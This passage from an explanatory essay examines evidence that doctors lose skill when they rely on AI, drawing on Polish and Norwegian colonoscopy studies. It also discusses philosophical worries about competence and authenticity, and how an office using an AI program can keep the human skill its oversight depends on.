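The rate with AI was also lower than the rate before AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Something such as time pressure could have affected all the later examinations, or doctors could have looked less carefully even when the AI was on.

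Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience, so they probably didn't forget how to recognize polyps within three months. Lower motivation and focus are still bad for patients at the time, but they may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### The Norwegian follow-up

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than the one used in the Polish study.

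| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. But for the experienced doctors, the result doesn't rule out a fall from 28 to roughly 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the loss in Poland.

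Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The less experienced doctors could also have lost some skill by using AI while gaining more from ordinary practice, since their final phase came, on average, about two years after they joined the study. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

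Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI didn't decline over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Many other things can affect a doctor's performance over three years, so this study doesn't settle the question either.

### Competence and authenticity

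Philosophers also worry that decision support can make its users less autonomous. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this worry to particular fields of skill. On this account, a caseworker is autonomous in assessing claims if she can make informed judgements about them (competence) and the values that guide her are really her own (authenticity). She could lose this autonomy at work while remaining fully autonomous in the rest of her life.

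They argue that AI can weaken competence immediately. A radiologist learns to recognise when an MRI scan has gone wrong, for example because the patient breathed at the wrong moment. AI systems rarely show signs that something has gone wrong, so the user can't tell when to rely on the output and when to stop and think. Her certainty or doubt no longer matches how well the decision is going.

Competence can also decline over years. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers as they relied more on AI, and auditors who performed audit tasks worse than equally experienced colleagues because they had worked mainly with support software. Doctors who had relied on AI also felt less confident diagnosing patients themselves, which may make them reluctant to override a machine even when they are right.

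People may also fail to acquire a skill. In one experiment, students who reviewed each other's work gave useful comments with AI prompts but wrote shorter and vaguer ones when the prompts stopped. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment didn't test long-term effects.

The authenticity argument is that using AI to reach a goal can change what people value without their noticing. Suppose a caseworker joined the office to help people who can't work. After two years with a screen that shows how many claims she has cleared and how often she agreed with the program, she may care mostly about those numbers. Training and colleagues also change people's values, so the change alone doesn't make hers inauthentic. A reasonable test is whether she would accept the change if she knew how it happened.

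Tools have always weakened some human skills. Calculators made people worse at mental arithmetic, but few people regret it, because they can now do harder calculations and spend their effort on other things. Buijsman and colleagues accept much of this argument. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided may lose nothing important if she produces better code with AI. But they think losing the ability to make decisions, or control over one's own values, is much more serious.

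The comparison with calculators works as long as nobody relies on the user to catch the tool's mistakes. An office that lets a program check contribution records doesn't need caseworkers who can check them quickly by hand, provided that something else would reveal a fault. But if the office relies on the caseworker to catch wrong capacity scores, she has to be able to assess capacity for work herself, even though the program makes that skill unnecessary for ordinary claims.

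### Keeping the skill that oversight needs

A division of work can therefore succeed for several years while gradually removing people's ability to oversee it. The share of errors that the caseworker catches, which is part of the break-even formula, can change over time. She will override the program less often as she loses skill, but also if the program improves, so the office can't tell from its records which has happened.

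If a program awards the 40 easiest of a caseworker's 60 daily claims, experienced staff have more time for the difficult ones, but beginners never get to practise on the easy ones. Experienced reviewers seem to catch more errors, so the office needs some other way for beginners to gain experience.

Buijsman and colleagues propose four kinds of safeguard:

- warnings about when the system is likely to fail;
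- a careful division of roles between people and machines;
- training that protects skills;
- points in the process that make users pause and consider what they are trying to achieve.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future studies look at AI that explains its output and at techniques that force doctors to think for themselves. Neither their study nor the Norwegian one tested whether a safeguard preserves skill.

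The Polish results cast doubt on the most natural remedy, regular practice without AI. After AI arrived, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell anyway. If AI was the cause, alternating between days with and without it wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Longer periods without AI might work better, since the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after they stopped using it, but that trial wasn't designed to compare practice schedules. Practice with feedback also seems more promising than practice alone, because a caseworker who never learns which of her decisions were wrong has little chance to improve.

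Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because they were the ones whose detection improved. That makes sense for their current patients. But even the less experienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so the results are weak evidence about people who learn with AI from their first day. Until there is better evidence, the benefits office would be wise to have new caseworkers assess their first few hundred claims without the capacity score.

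The office should also measure whether its staff are losing skill. It could regularly give caseworkers some claims without the program's output and have the panel check their decisions. It would need roughly 900 such claims in each period, or 30 from each of 30 caseworkers, to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent. If accuracy falls, the office can give caseworkers more practice, or stop counting them as a safeguard and rely more on the panel, whose members would then also have to keep assessing claims without the program.
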